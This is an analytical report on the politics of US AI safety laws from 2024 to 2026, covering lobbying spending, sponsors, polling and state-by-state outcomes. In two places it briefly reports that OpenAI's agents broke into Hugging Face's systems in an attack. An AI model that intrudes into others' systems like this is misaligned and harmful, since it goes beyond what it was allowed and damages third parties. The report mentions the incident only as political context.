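The timing of candidates' statements on AI policy could provide earlier evidence of whether the spending changed their positions. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries partly because it thought money could shape candidates' approach to AI policy at that stage, according to UA.News. If it was right, some candidates should have adopted its position only after meeting its representatives or receiving its support. Evidence that the candidates it backed already agreed with it would support the simpler explanation that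 it funded existing allies.

Leading the Future's donors may also benefit without any recorded votes. NDTV Profit noted that access to a few lawmakers can help an industry block a bill or win concessions. Members who decline to sponsor a bill, or quietly ask for a narrower definition, would help the network even if they later voted for the final text. It plans to spend again in 2028, so members will have to consider its next campaign as well as its last one when they decide what to do in 2027.

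## Whether money for regulation offset money against it

Supporters of AI regulation outspent Leading the Future in the Bores primary, but they had no comparable election network when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. If their money offset the industry's in the fights over bills, it did so mostly through advocacy groups, grants, fellowships and lobbying, and the public record of that spending is much less complete than the record of election spending.

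### What safety donors paid for

In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means suggesting it to a legislator and then campaigning for it. The three sponsors of SB 1047 issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice (now Encode), which began as a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive organisation with mainly economic concerns. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

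Some of Encode's money comes from donors worried about catastrophic risk. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account of the safety movement, lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among Encode's publicly disclosed supporters.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, started earlier and concentrated on Washington. Politico reported that it was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023). It worked through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement "a conflict of interest", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.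 Horizon replied that it had no particular policy goals and did not screen fellows for their views.

Free expert staff are close to what Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy, and these staff could have affected which risks Congress discussed. But Congress passed no frontier safety law, so the fellowships can't have caused one to pass.

Much of the donors' money pays for research. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research. That is more than 11 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Research can change officials' minds, but a governor deciding on a bill may never see it.

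### Spending on each bill

Most of the available figures for California and Washington, D.C., are companies' totals for lobbying on all subjects, with the California totals reported by CalMatters. In the first half of 2025, during the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, eight large technology, AI and social media companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying, according to Issue One. Anthropic, which opposed the moratorium, spent $920,000 in the second quarter, according to Axios.

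The figures for New York relate more closely to a single bill. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation there in 2025. According to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities, probably spent $17,000 to $25,000 in a month on ads against the RAISE Act. The ads may have reached more than two million people.

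In the table, "not found" means that no published total came to light, not that nobody spent anything.

| Fight | Money against regulation | Money for regulation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Google: about $950,000, July to September, without its payments to the two groups that fought the journalism bills. OpenAI: nearly $140,000, full year | Not found | The sponsors' totals, and how much anyone spent on this bill |
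| Moratorium, 2025 | Eight companies: $36 million, January to June | Anthropic: $920,000, April to June | Advocacy groups' totals, and how much concerned the moratorium |
| SB 53, 2025 | Meta: at least $4.6 million. OpenAI: over $155,000. Both full year | Anthropic: over $200,000, full year | The sponsors' and trade groups' totals, and how much concerned this bill |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | American Innovators Network: at least $300,000. AI Alliance: $17,000 to $25,000 | Not found | Supporters' lobbying, and Google's and Meta's |

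The spending data has the largest gaps on the side of regulation. No lobbying totals were found for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Future of Life Institute or Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. Advocacy groups' budgets can matter. TechEquity, Catherine Bracy's nonprofit, spent nearly $200,000 on state advocacy in 2025, more than OpenAI spent on lobbying in California, although not all of TechEquity's spending concerned AI safety. The table omits Illinois's SB 315 because no spending figures were found for either side.

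Spending figures are available for both sides in two of the fights. The companies' totals were more than 20 times Anthropic's for SB 53, and the imbalance was probably similar for the moratorium. These ratios are weak evidence of what each side spent on the bills themselves, because the totals cover other subjects too. San Francisco Public Press reports that Anthropic spent $200,000 to influence SB 53, but CalMatters gives about the same figure for all of Anthropic's California lobbying that year.

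Anthropic first reported lobbying expenses in California in 2025, the year after Wiener rewrote parts of SB 1047 to meet its objections. It therefore influenced the bill's text without reporting any state lobbying, so disclosed spending does not reflect that influence.

### Where to count Anthropic

Anthropic develops frontier models and also funds the campaign to regulate them, so the spending totals for each side depend heavily on where its money is counted. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic as part of a single AI industry, whose companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. If that sum includes the $40 million Anthropic gave to Public First, moving that money to the other side leaves more than $140 million against $40 million. Stretton similarly attributed the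 fellowships to the AI industry, which he described as "inserting its staffers into Congress", though their funder was a foundation concerned about AI's risks.

Critics say Anthropic's money should be counted with the industry's because the company wants rules that suit it. Earle (2026) reports in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers see a disguised power grab. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

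Anthropic says it gave money because AI policy will soon affect nearly every part of public life and few organised groups were working for safeguards. "We don't want to sit on the sidelines while these policies are developed," it wrote about its first gift to Public First (quoted in Urwin, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*).

The laws give the critics only limited support. Their heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so they would be an odd way to shut out start-ups. They could still burden a large competitor that had done less safety work than Anthropic, though Anthropic could benefit from that and still believe in the rules. Its requests on SB 1047 look more self-interested, since it wanted the bill enforced only after harm had occurred, but its competitors would have benefited from that change too.

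Classifying money by a group's position on a particular bill or clause makes more sense than classifying it by group. Anthropic helped weaken SB 1047 and then gave it cautious support. OpenAI opposed that bill but backed SB 315. ARI campaigned against a federal draft that contained safety duties because the draft would also have preempted state laws. Leicht, who liked the draft, writes in *The Flood* that ARI's advertisements linked preemption to murders and school shootings and did not mention the safety duties.

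Some of Anthropic's lobbying was neither for nor against AI safety legislation. Its federal lobbying spending was $210,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and rose to $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. That spring it lobbied on AI safety standards, but also on military procurement, health care and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Commerce Department had just imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, so part of the money was probably spent defending its business.

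### Why equal spending need not cancel out

Economists often describe lobbying as a contest in which each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total pressure. In a simple version, the chance that an official sides with the safety groups is:

chance = √S ÷ (√S + a × √I)

S and I are the amounts, in millions of dollars, that the safety groups and the industry spend on this decision. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so four times the money produces only twice the pressure. The number a measures the industry's advantage in access. If a is 3, the industry gets three times as much pressure as the safety groups from the same spending. All the numbers in the table are invented.

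| Situation | S | I | a | Chance for the safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending and equal access | 4 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Equal spending, but the industry has better access | 4 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| As above, but only a quarter of the safety money reaches this decision | 1 | 4 | 3 | 14% |
| Safety groups spend enough to make up for worse access | 36 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| Small safety budget, equal access | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 20% |

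With these numbers, the safety groups would have to spend nine times as much as the industry to make up for the industry's better access. But diminishing returns can also help the side with less money. In the last row, the safety groups have a sixteenth of the industry's money and still win one time in five.

Some of the industry's access took years to build. Google spent $6.2 million lobbying California officials between 2005 and 2023, according to LAist, while the groups behind SB 1047 were mostly new to Sacramento. Andreessen Horowitz gained access more quickly by hiring a lobbyist who was already close to Newsom. The safety groups also had an advantage with one important official, Wiener, who was carrying their bill.

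The two sides also spent their money through different channels. A research grant or a fellowship in Washington might be valuable for years without changing a governor's mind in September. Safety donors may also face severely diminishing returns because they have few organisations to fund. Leicht counts only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington and warns that a large increase in funding could give them more than they can use well.

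The model can't show that money decided a real bill, because nobody can measure *a* directly. Inferring it from a bill's outcome would mean assuming that lobbying caused the outcome. The model also leaves out voters, the quality of the arguments and an official's own opinion. If Newsom had already decided to veto SB 1047, neither side's spending would have mattered.

### Did safety money get the bills written?

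In California, money for regulation very probably helped. Wiener got the idea for SB 1047 partly from gatherings in San Francisco where researchers and activists discussed AI, and supporters credit the bill's three sponsors with many of its details. One sponsor, Economic Security California Action, contributed the plan for a public computing cluster. Without the sponsors, Wiener might still have written an AI bill, but probably a different one. Two of them went on to work on SB 53 after SB 1047 was vetoed, which gave the campaign some continuity.

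The case is weaker in New York. Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and had worked in the technology industry. He told Transformer that he wrote the RAISE Act because companies had not lived up to the spirit of safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He also sent drafts to the companies. Safety groups supported the bill, but that doesn't show their donors were responsible for it.

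The Stanford Review makes a broader claim about Congress, pointing out that Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Ted Lieu's campaign committee and the largest to Jay Obernolte's, and that both men introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Since companies can't give to federal candidates directly, this money must have come from employees or a PAC. The attack is a simpler explanation for the timing of Lieu's bill. Obernolte had been working on his since at least June, and ARI, the advocacy group closest to Public First, opposed its preemption clause.

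### Did it match the industry when officials decided?

The disclosed figures contain no evidence that money for AI regulation offset money against it in 2024 or 2025. For SB 1047, they are too incomplete to rule this out, but the bill's opponents had hired lobbyists with personal ties to the governor, and there is no record of its sponsors doing anything comparable.

Money for and against regulation was closer to even in New York in one respect, because supporters of the RAISE Act raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul at a single event. She still replaced most of the bill's text. Senator Andrew Gounardes said that during the final negotiations "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". Anthropic could have done little to help the bill through the legislature, since it registered to lobby in New York only in July 2025, a month after the bill passed, according to Bloomberg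 Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Google's parent company and Meta were concentrating their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act.

The moratorium's defeat shows that supporters of regulation could win without matching the industry's money. They were almost certainly outspent, but they had allies in the Senate who opposed the moratorium for their own reasons. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was spending more on federal lobbying than OpenAI, though only about a third as much as Meta.

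### Did it provoke the industry's campaign?

The safety bills brought some companies into state politics. OpenAI began lobbying in California in 2024, the year of SB 1047. If donors helped write that bill, they indirectly provoked some of the lobbying against it. But technology companies also fight bills that have nothing to do with these donors. Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies tried to stop his bill to protect children online two years earlier.

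In elections, money against regulation mostly provoked money for it. Leading the Future started in August 2025, before Public First. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that Guardrails Alliance formed to counter Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Axios that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising (Curi, *AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026). He said he was moved by the thought that politicians might be afraid to speak because a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" could attack them. He gave to candidates of both parties.

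Future safety money may provoke more opposition than past money did. According to Stan, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected in September 2026 that AI fortunes would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. That figure covers all causes, but even 1% of it would be $400 million a year. Leicht warns that money spent too narrowly and visibly "galvanises opponents", and Curi reports that Trump's allies have already begun attacking Anthropic and safety advocates connected with effective altruism.

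## Public opinion and the attention each fight drew

Most polls found that Californians supported SB 1047, yet Newsom vetoed it. One reason officials sometimes go against the polls may be that voters can favour a bill without caring much about it. Support also varied between polls because each pollster described the bill differently.

### How wording changed support for SB 1047

In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) presented a survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates oversight of AI. The survey found that 59% of California voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it. AIPI (2024) reports that it told respondents developers would be liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions", then gave both sides' arguments, including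 the warning that the bill would push companies out of California. Technology workers supported the bill by 64% to 17%, according to AIPI's *New Poll*.

A month later, Rosenblatt (2024) reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that 46% of likely voters opposed the bill and 28% supported it. His firm, Bold Decision, surveyed 1,005 people online from 9 to 12 August. His memo names no client, but Astral Codex Ten says the bill's opponents released the poll. The question about the bill included claims that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats" and that firms might take jobs elsewhere, but it included no argument for the bill. The preceding question included a claim that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years.

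The reference to small start-ups was misleading, since the bill covered only developers of very expensive models. The mention of a new state agency was fairer, because Wiener did not drop the planned Frontier Model Division until three days after the polling ended.

The most trustworthy of these polls is the one that AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full question, which listed the bill's main duties, then supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. Among 1,018 likely voters surveyed online on 13 and 14 September, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. A majority of Republicans, 53%, also supported it.

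The same people were less enthusiastic when AIPI asked which side they agreed with more. The supporters' lead shrank after a longer set of arguments, and again when the survey named prominent people on each side, such as Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it.

| Poll | What respondents read | For | Against | Lead for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Liability for careless developers, then both sides' arguments | 59% | 20% | 39 points |
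| Rosenblatt, August | Fines, bureaucrats and lost jobs | 28% | 46% | −18 points |
| AIPI with Ball, September | The bill's duties, then one argument from each side | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
| Same survey | More arguments from each side | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| Same survey | Names of supporters and opponents | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

The leads in the joint poll's first question and the August poll differ by 55 points. Both polls have margins of error of about three points, so chance can't explain the gap. The warning about companies leaving California can't explain it either, because AIPI's July question also included that warning. The most likely cause is that the August poll was one-sided.

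The highest figures came from Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors. Its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill, and that an earlier poll had found 77% support among California voters.

Most Californians would probably have supported SB 1047 if they had heard a fair description of it. But few seem to have had a settled opinion, and a governor who saw all these polls could reasonably expect negative advertising to reduce that support. AIPI's *Poll* found that 65% of Californians supported the bill as it stood while Anthropic was asking for amendments, but Wiener still made several of the changes.

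### The moratorium and the later state bills

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, polled 1,022 voters on the proposed moratorium. Echelon Insights conducted the poll, and the results came out at the end of May 2025, according to *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* (2025). Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59% of voters opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, although their party's leaders were promoting it.

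Opposition rose to 70% when pollsters told respondents that blocking state laws "could roll back protections for kids and teens". That wording is leading, but it also resembles the case Marsha Blackburn made in the Senate, so the result may show which argument worked best against the moratorium.

The evidence on public support for the state bills that became law is weaker. San Francisco Public Press reports 84% support for New York's RAISE Act without giving the pollster, the date or the question. The SB 1047 polls showed that such a figure is hard to interpret without the question. The 73 favourable letters to legislators are not a reliable measure of public opinion, because many came from safety groups, start-ups and investors with a particular interest in the bill. Polls on SB 53 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether it was more popular than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

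Public support alone explains little about how these measures fared. Newsom vetoed a popular bill and Hochul rewrote another, though the Senate sided with the majority of the public on the moratorium.

### Whether attention rose

Differences in AI's salience might explain outcomes that differences in public support can't. AI was not a leading issue at the time of the SB 1047 veto. Even AIPI, which had reason to emphasize the subject, described AI as "less salient as a political issue than other topics" when announcing its joint poll with Ball. By early 2026 AI still ranked only 29th of 39 issues, but its importance to voters had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year, according to Blue Rose Research (2026).

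Opinion also became more negative. Quinnipiac (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from about the same time, in which 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. In NBC's exit poll that November, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it.

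Polls seem to contradict each other on how much data centres mattered to voters. In an NBC poll in October 2026, only 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reported that in the exit poll a few weeks later, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor.

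The two results are compatible, because respondents had to choose one issue in the October poll but could say that many issues mattered in the exit poll. Voters in NBC's exit poll also chose a single top issue, but AI was not among the six choices, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). The economy came first with 39%, followed by the state of democracy with 33%. Most voters thus saw data centres as a secondary concern, and very few saw them as the main one.

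The table sets these signs of attention beside decisions made at about the same time.

| Period | Sign of public attention | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2024 | 42% of likely California voters had heard "a lot" about AI | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 |
| Early 2026 | AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but was rising fastest | New York weakened the RAISE Act |
| June–July 2026 | 48% of registered voters nationwide had heard "a lot" about AI | Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires audits |
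| September–October 2026 | 3% named AI data centres as the top issue | Newsom signed two more AI bills, and Congress passed no safety law |

The 42% comes from Rosenblatt and the 48% from Narrative Strategies (2026). The two surveys covered different populations, so they don't show a reliable trend. They do suggest that most people were already hearing about AI in 2024, and that their level of worry changed afterwards rather than their awareness. Counts of news stories and internet searches for each bill would better measure the attention it drew, since a person can hear about AI every day without learning that a safety bill exists.

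Outcomes followed public attention only loosely. States passed more frontier safety laws as AI became more prominent, and the Illinois law demands more than California's did. But Congress passed none when concern was at its highest, and the California framework that Newsom signed in September 2026 is voluntary. SB 1047 also failed, even though it drew film stars, members of Congress and far more press coverage than most state bills. Those who think public attention explains the outcomes have to argue that ordinary voters had not noticed the bill.

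### What made people pay attention

Data centres did the most to turn AI into a local issue. In November, voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them.

People's reasons for objecting are less clear. Reason says that voters worry mainly about electricity prices. But Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey in which researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Only 10% mentioned utility costs, compared with 28% who mentioned the environment and 13% who expressed a broad distrust of AI. Price matters more when a pollster brings it up. Opposition rose to almost 60% when respondents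 considered a hypothetical $50 increase in costs, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*.

Jobs were another concern. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek panel that young union members feared for careers they had just begun. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, had heard similar worries from skilled programmers among his students. He thought AI executives had made people more anxious by warning about job losses themselves. These are the impressions of two well-placed observers, neither of whom measured how many voters felt this way.

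NDTV Profit links the growing concern in 2026 partly to a series of AI-enabled hacks. The hacks may have made the dangers of advanced models easier to imagine, but they can't have started the shift in opinion. Majorities had already told Quinnipiac and NBC in March that they expected AI to do more harm than good, and OpenAI's agents didn't break into Hugging Face's systems until July. Pritzker also signed the Illinois law before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack.

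The industry's own campaigning drew some attention to the bills. Senator Andrew Gounardes joked to San Francisco Public Press that text messages to New Yorkers claimed the RAISE Act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". People who received such messages may have been hearing of the bill for the first time. The super PAC attacks on Alex Bores also drew attention to AI, but probably did less to inform voters outside his district.

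### Do voters care about frontier safety rules?

Sceptics reply that little of this concern is about the dangers frontier bills address. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said his post-election survey found AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the issues that drove people's votes. Mamo said the voters he met felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

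Ball had noticed something similar in 2024. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted, he wrote that some of the actors who supported SB 1047 dismissed the possibility of catastrophe and liked anything that "hurts AI". If most voters resemble those actors, a politician could satisfy them by blocking a data centre or regulating chatbots, without imposing rules on frontier developers.

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but he promised to stop issuing data centre permits as the backlash grew, Nazzaro and Frazin reported. He changed his position quickly on an issue that was visible to voters, but the change did not require anyone to test a model or report an incident. Lau and colleagues rely on an exit poll question about data centres when they say that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy, but that question is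 weak evidence of a mandate for safety audits.

The sceptics' case has limits. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In AIPI's joint poll with Ball, 54% were more worried about bad actors misusing AI and 31% about big technology companies gaining too much power. Respondents were choosing between two worries the pollsters had supplied, but the result suggests that people take the dangers that motivate frontier bills seriously when somebody raises them. Voters may also leave the details to politicians, as they do on most technical subjects. If so, a general demand for tougher treatment of AI companies would help a safety bill if its sponsors could present it as a response.

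### What the record would look like if salience mattered more than money

If public attention mattered more than industry spending, the laws should have become stricter between 2024 and 2026, even as that spending rose. Sponsors should also have kept more of their original text when a bill was in the news than when few people were following it.

Part of the record fits Culpepper's account, in which business has more power over issues that get little public attention. Legislators narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections in the bill's last weeks with little public notice, while the heavily publicised moratorium was defeated almost unanimously. But lobbying money might also have the most effect in private negotiations, so a pattern of quiet concessions does little to show whether low attention or spending explains the results.

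The strictness of the laws is a better test of whether public attention matters, and it provides only modest evidence that it does. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are both weaker than SB 1047, although the public was more worried about AI when they took shape. Illinois went further than either, but with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Spending and public concern rose together from 2024 to 2026, which makes their effects hard to separate. They would be easier to separate if a well-publicised safety bill passed intact despite an expensive campaign by all the major developers, or if an obscure bill failed or lost its main duties when companies had spent almost nothing against it. No frontier bill so far is a clear example of either.

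## Why industry lobbying succeeded in some places and failed in others

California and New York are a narrow basis for judging how far lobbying works, because California is home to most of the leading AI companies and New York took much of its law from California. Colorado, Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and Utah have also fought over major AI bills, with very different results. Only Illinois's SB 315 and Utah's HB 286 were frontier safety bills. The Colorado and Virginia bills were broader and dealt with automated decisions about things like jobs and loans, while Connecticut's SB 5 was a large package with one section on frontier developers. A broad bill puts duties on banks, hospitals and employers as well as AI companies, which gives the AI companies many more allies against it.

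### Colorado and Virginia

Colorado's 2024 act required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about employment, housing, loans and health care, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado's AI Law Delayed Until June 2026*. Governor Jared Polis signed it but, according to the law firm Littler, wrote to legislators at the same time asking them to simplify its "complex compliance regime". They tried in the next regular session and failed. In August 2025, as the state faced a budget shortfall of about $1 billion, Polis called a special session, and legislators took up the AI act again.

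More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence the main bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis quoted in Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. Colorado has 100 legislators, so there were about three lobbyists for every two of them. Amazon and large health care companies each hired several. Consumer and labour groups complained that technology and venture capital interests had "moved the goalposts during negotiations", according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. The talks collapsed, and legislators only postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) argued that the delay gave the industry another session in which to weaken the act or get it repealed.

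Colorado legislators did weaken the state's AI act. In May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that requires notices and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to assess a system's impact. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both laws. He told a committee that the first could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies had spent, News From The States (2026) reported.

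Rodriguez took part in the negotiations, but he was also explaining his own defeat. Polis had asked for a simpler law 15 months before the special session, so the 150 lobbyists can't have prompted that request, though earlier lobbying might have. The opposition also extended well beyond technology companies. Polis's working group on the act included hospitals and school districts, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The act would probably have been revised even if AI companies had not lobbied, but their lobbyists may well have affected how much of it survived.

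Federal pressure is easier to connect to the text of the replacement, which leaves out a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that after the federal lawsuit, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the old act that summer. But the legislature postponed the act in August 2025, four months before President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, so the order cannot explain the first delay.

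Virginia's HB 2094 also covered high-risk systems. According to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, it would have required developers to disclose the risks and limits of their systems, and businesses using those systems to have a risk management plan or follow a framework the industry supported. The bill passed both chambers narrowly in February 2025. On 19 February the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, to veto it, arguing that lawmakers should rely on existing laws first and that nobody had properly studied the effect on small businesses.

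Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March. He called it "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework", as quoted in Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*. He was especially concerned about start-ups. National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) puts the cost of compliance for developers at nearly $30 million, which would matter to small companies but hardly to Amazon or Google.

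The veto is evidence against the idea that better drafting would have saved these bills. Observers considered HB 2094 friendlier to business than Colorado's act, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025), but Youngkin still rejected it. Another possible explanation is Virginia's economic interests. Reed Smith's *Veto means no new AI regulation for the data center capital* connects the veto with the state's role as a centre for data centres, but the connection is loose because the bill regulated decisions about people, not data centres. Youngkin's reasons closely resemble the Chamber's, but a pro-business governor could easily have reached them without the Chamber's letter.

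### How Connecticut's governor came to sign

Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, stopped two AI bills and signed a third. Newsday (2024) reported that he threatened to veto the first in 2024 because he feared it would stifle innovation and make the state an outlier. Fortune (2024) reported that the Consumer Technology Association had written to legislators that the bill would place "significant new duties" on companies well beyond Connecticut.

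The bill's supporters tried again in 2025. They removed a ban on algorithmic discrimination to win votes, and the Senate passed the bill 32–4 (Craven, 2025, *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*). Governor Lamont still worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" that would scare off start-ups. After another veto threat, the House never voted on the bill (CT Mirror, 2025).

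SB 5 passed the Senate in 2026 by the same margin, 32–4, and then the House by 131–17. Senators had already been willing to regulate AI, so the important change was in Lamont's position. According to CT Mirror, he reached a deal with the bill's main author, Senator James Maroney, who added parts of two bills that Lamont had requested. After that, Lamont could not block the bill without also losing those proposals, which covered children's use of social media and chatbots, and a "regulatory sandbox" where companies could test products under lighter rules.

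Trade groups kept opposing the bill. On 29 April the Consumer Technology Association asked the House to narrow it. NetChoice (2026) asked Lamont for a veto on 6 May, and the trade group CCIA did the same a day later. NetChoice argued that parts of the bill violated the First Amendment, warned that the Justice Department's new task force might challenge the law, and reminded Lamont that his own administration had complained about a patchwork the year before. Lamont still signed the bill, and *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) quotes him as saying that Connecticut could "no longer wait for Washington, D.C. to do the right thing".

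This defeat for the trade groups is only weak evidence about frontier safety bills. SB 5 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, it doesn't require them to publish safety frameworks or report incidents to the state. Much of NetChoice's letter was about social media, including a health warning that would fill 75% of a user's screen.

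Business groups also had some success with the bill's details, although they may exaggerate it. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA) told its members in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) that it had helped limit the whistleblower rules to frontier developers and leave enforcement of the employment rules to the attorney general, with no private lawsuits. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), several unions asked legislators at the 4 March hearing to add a right for workers to sue, and a university consortium asked them to refine the definition of "frontier developer". The bill therefore seems to have already used the narrower term, and lacked a general right to sue, by the time of the hearing. CBIA may have helped keep the right to sue out, or may have lobbied before the hearing,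 but it may also have claimed credit for limits that Maroney had already chosen.

### Illinois and a divided industry

The trade groups' clearest defeat on a frontier safety bill was Illinois's SB 315. NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress all opposed it, mainly because it requires yearly independent audits. They argued that there were no certified auditors or agreed methods yet, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). TechNet told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The law gives everyone until 2028 to prepare for the audits, which partly addresses that objection.

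The companies with the most at stake disagreed with the trade groups. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 while legislators were considering it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". Unlike OpenAI's late endorsements in California, this support came early enough to influence votes.

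SB 315 also added little to what these companies already faced, since it is largely modelled on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits it added check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release a risky model.

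Whether the industry lost in Illinois depends on who counts as the industry. The trade groups lost, but two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, got a law they had supported. Their support may not have decided the outcome, because SB 315 passed by such wide margins that it might have passed comfortably even if both companies had opposed it. Governor Pritzker, who wanted "thoughtful guardrails", would probably have been hard to talk out of signing.

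### A one-sentence memo about Utah

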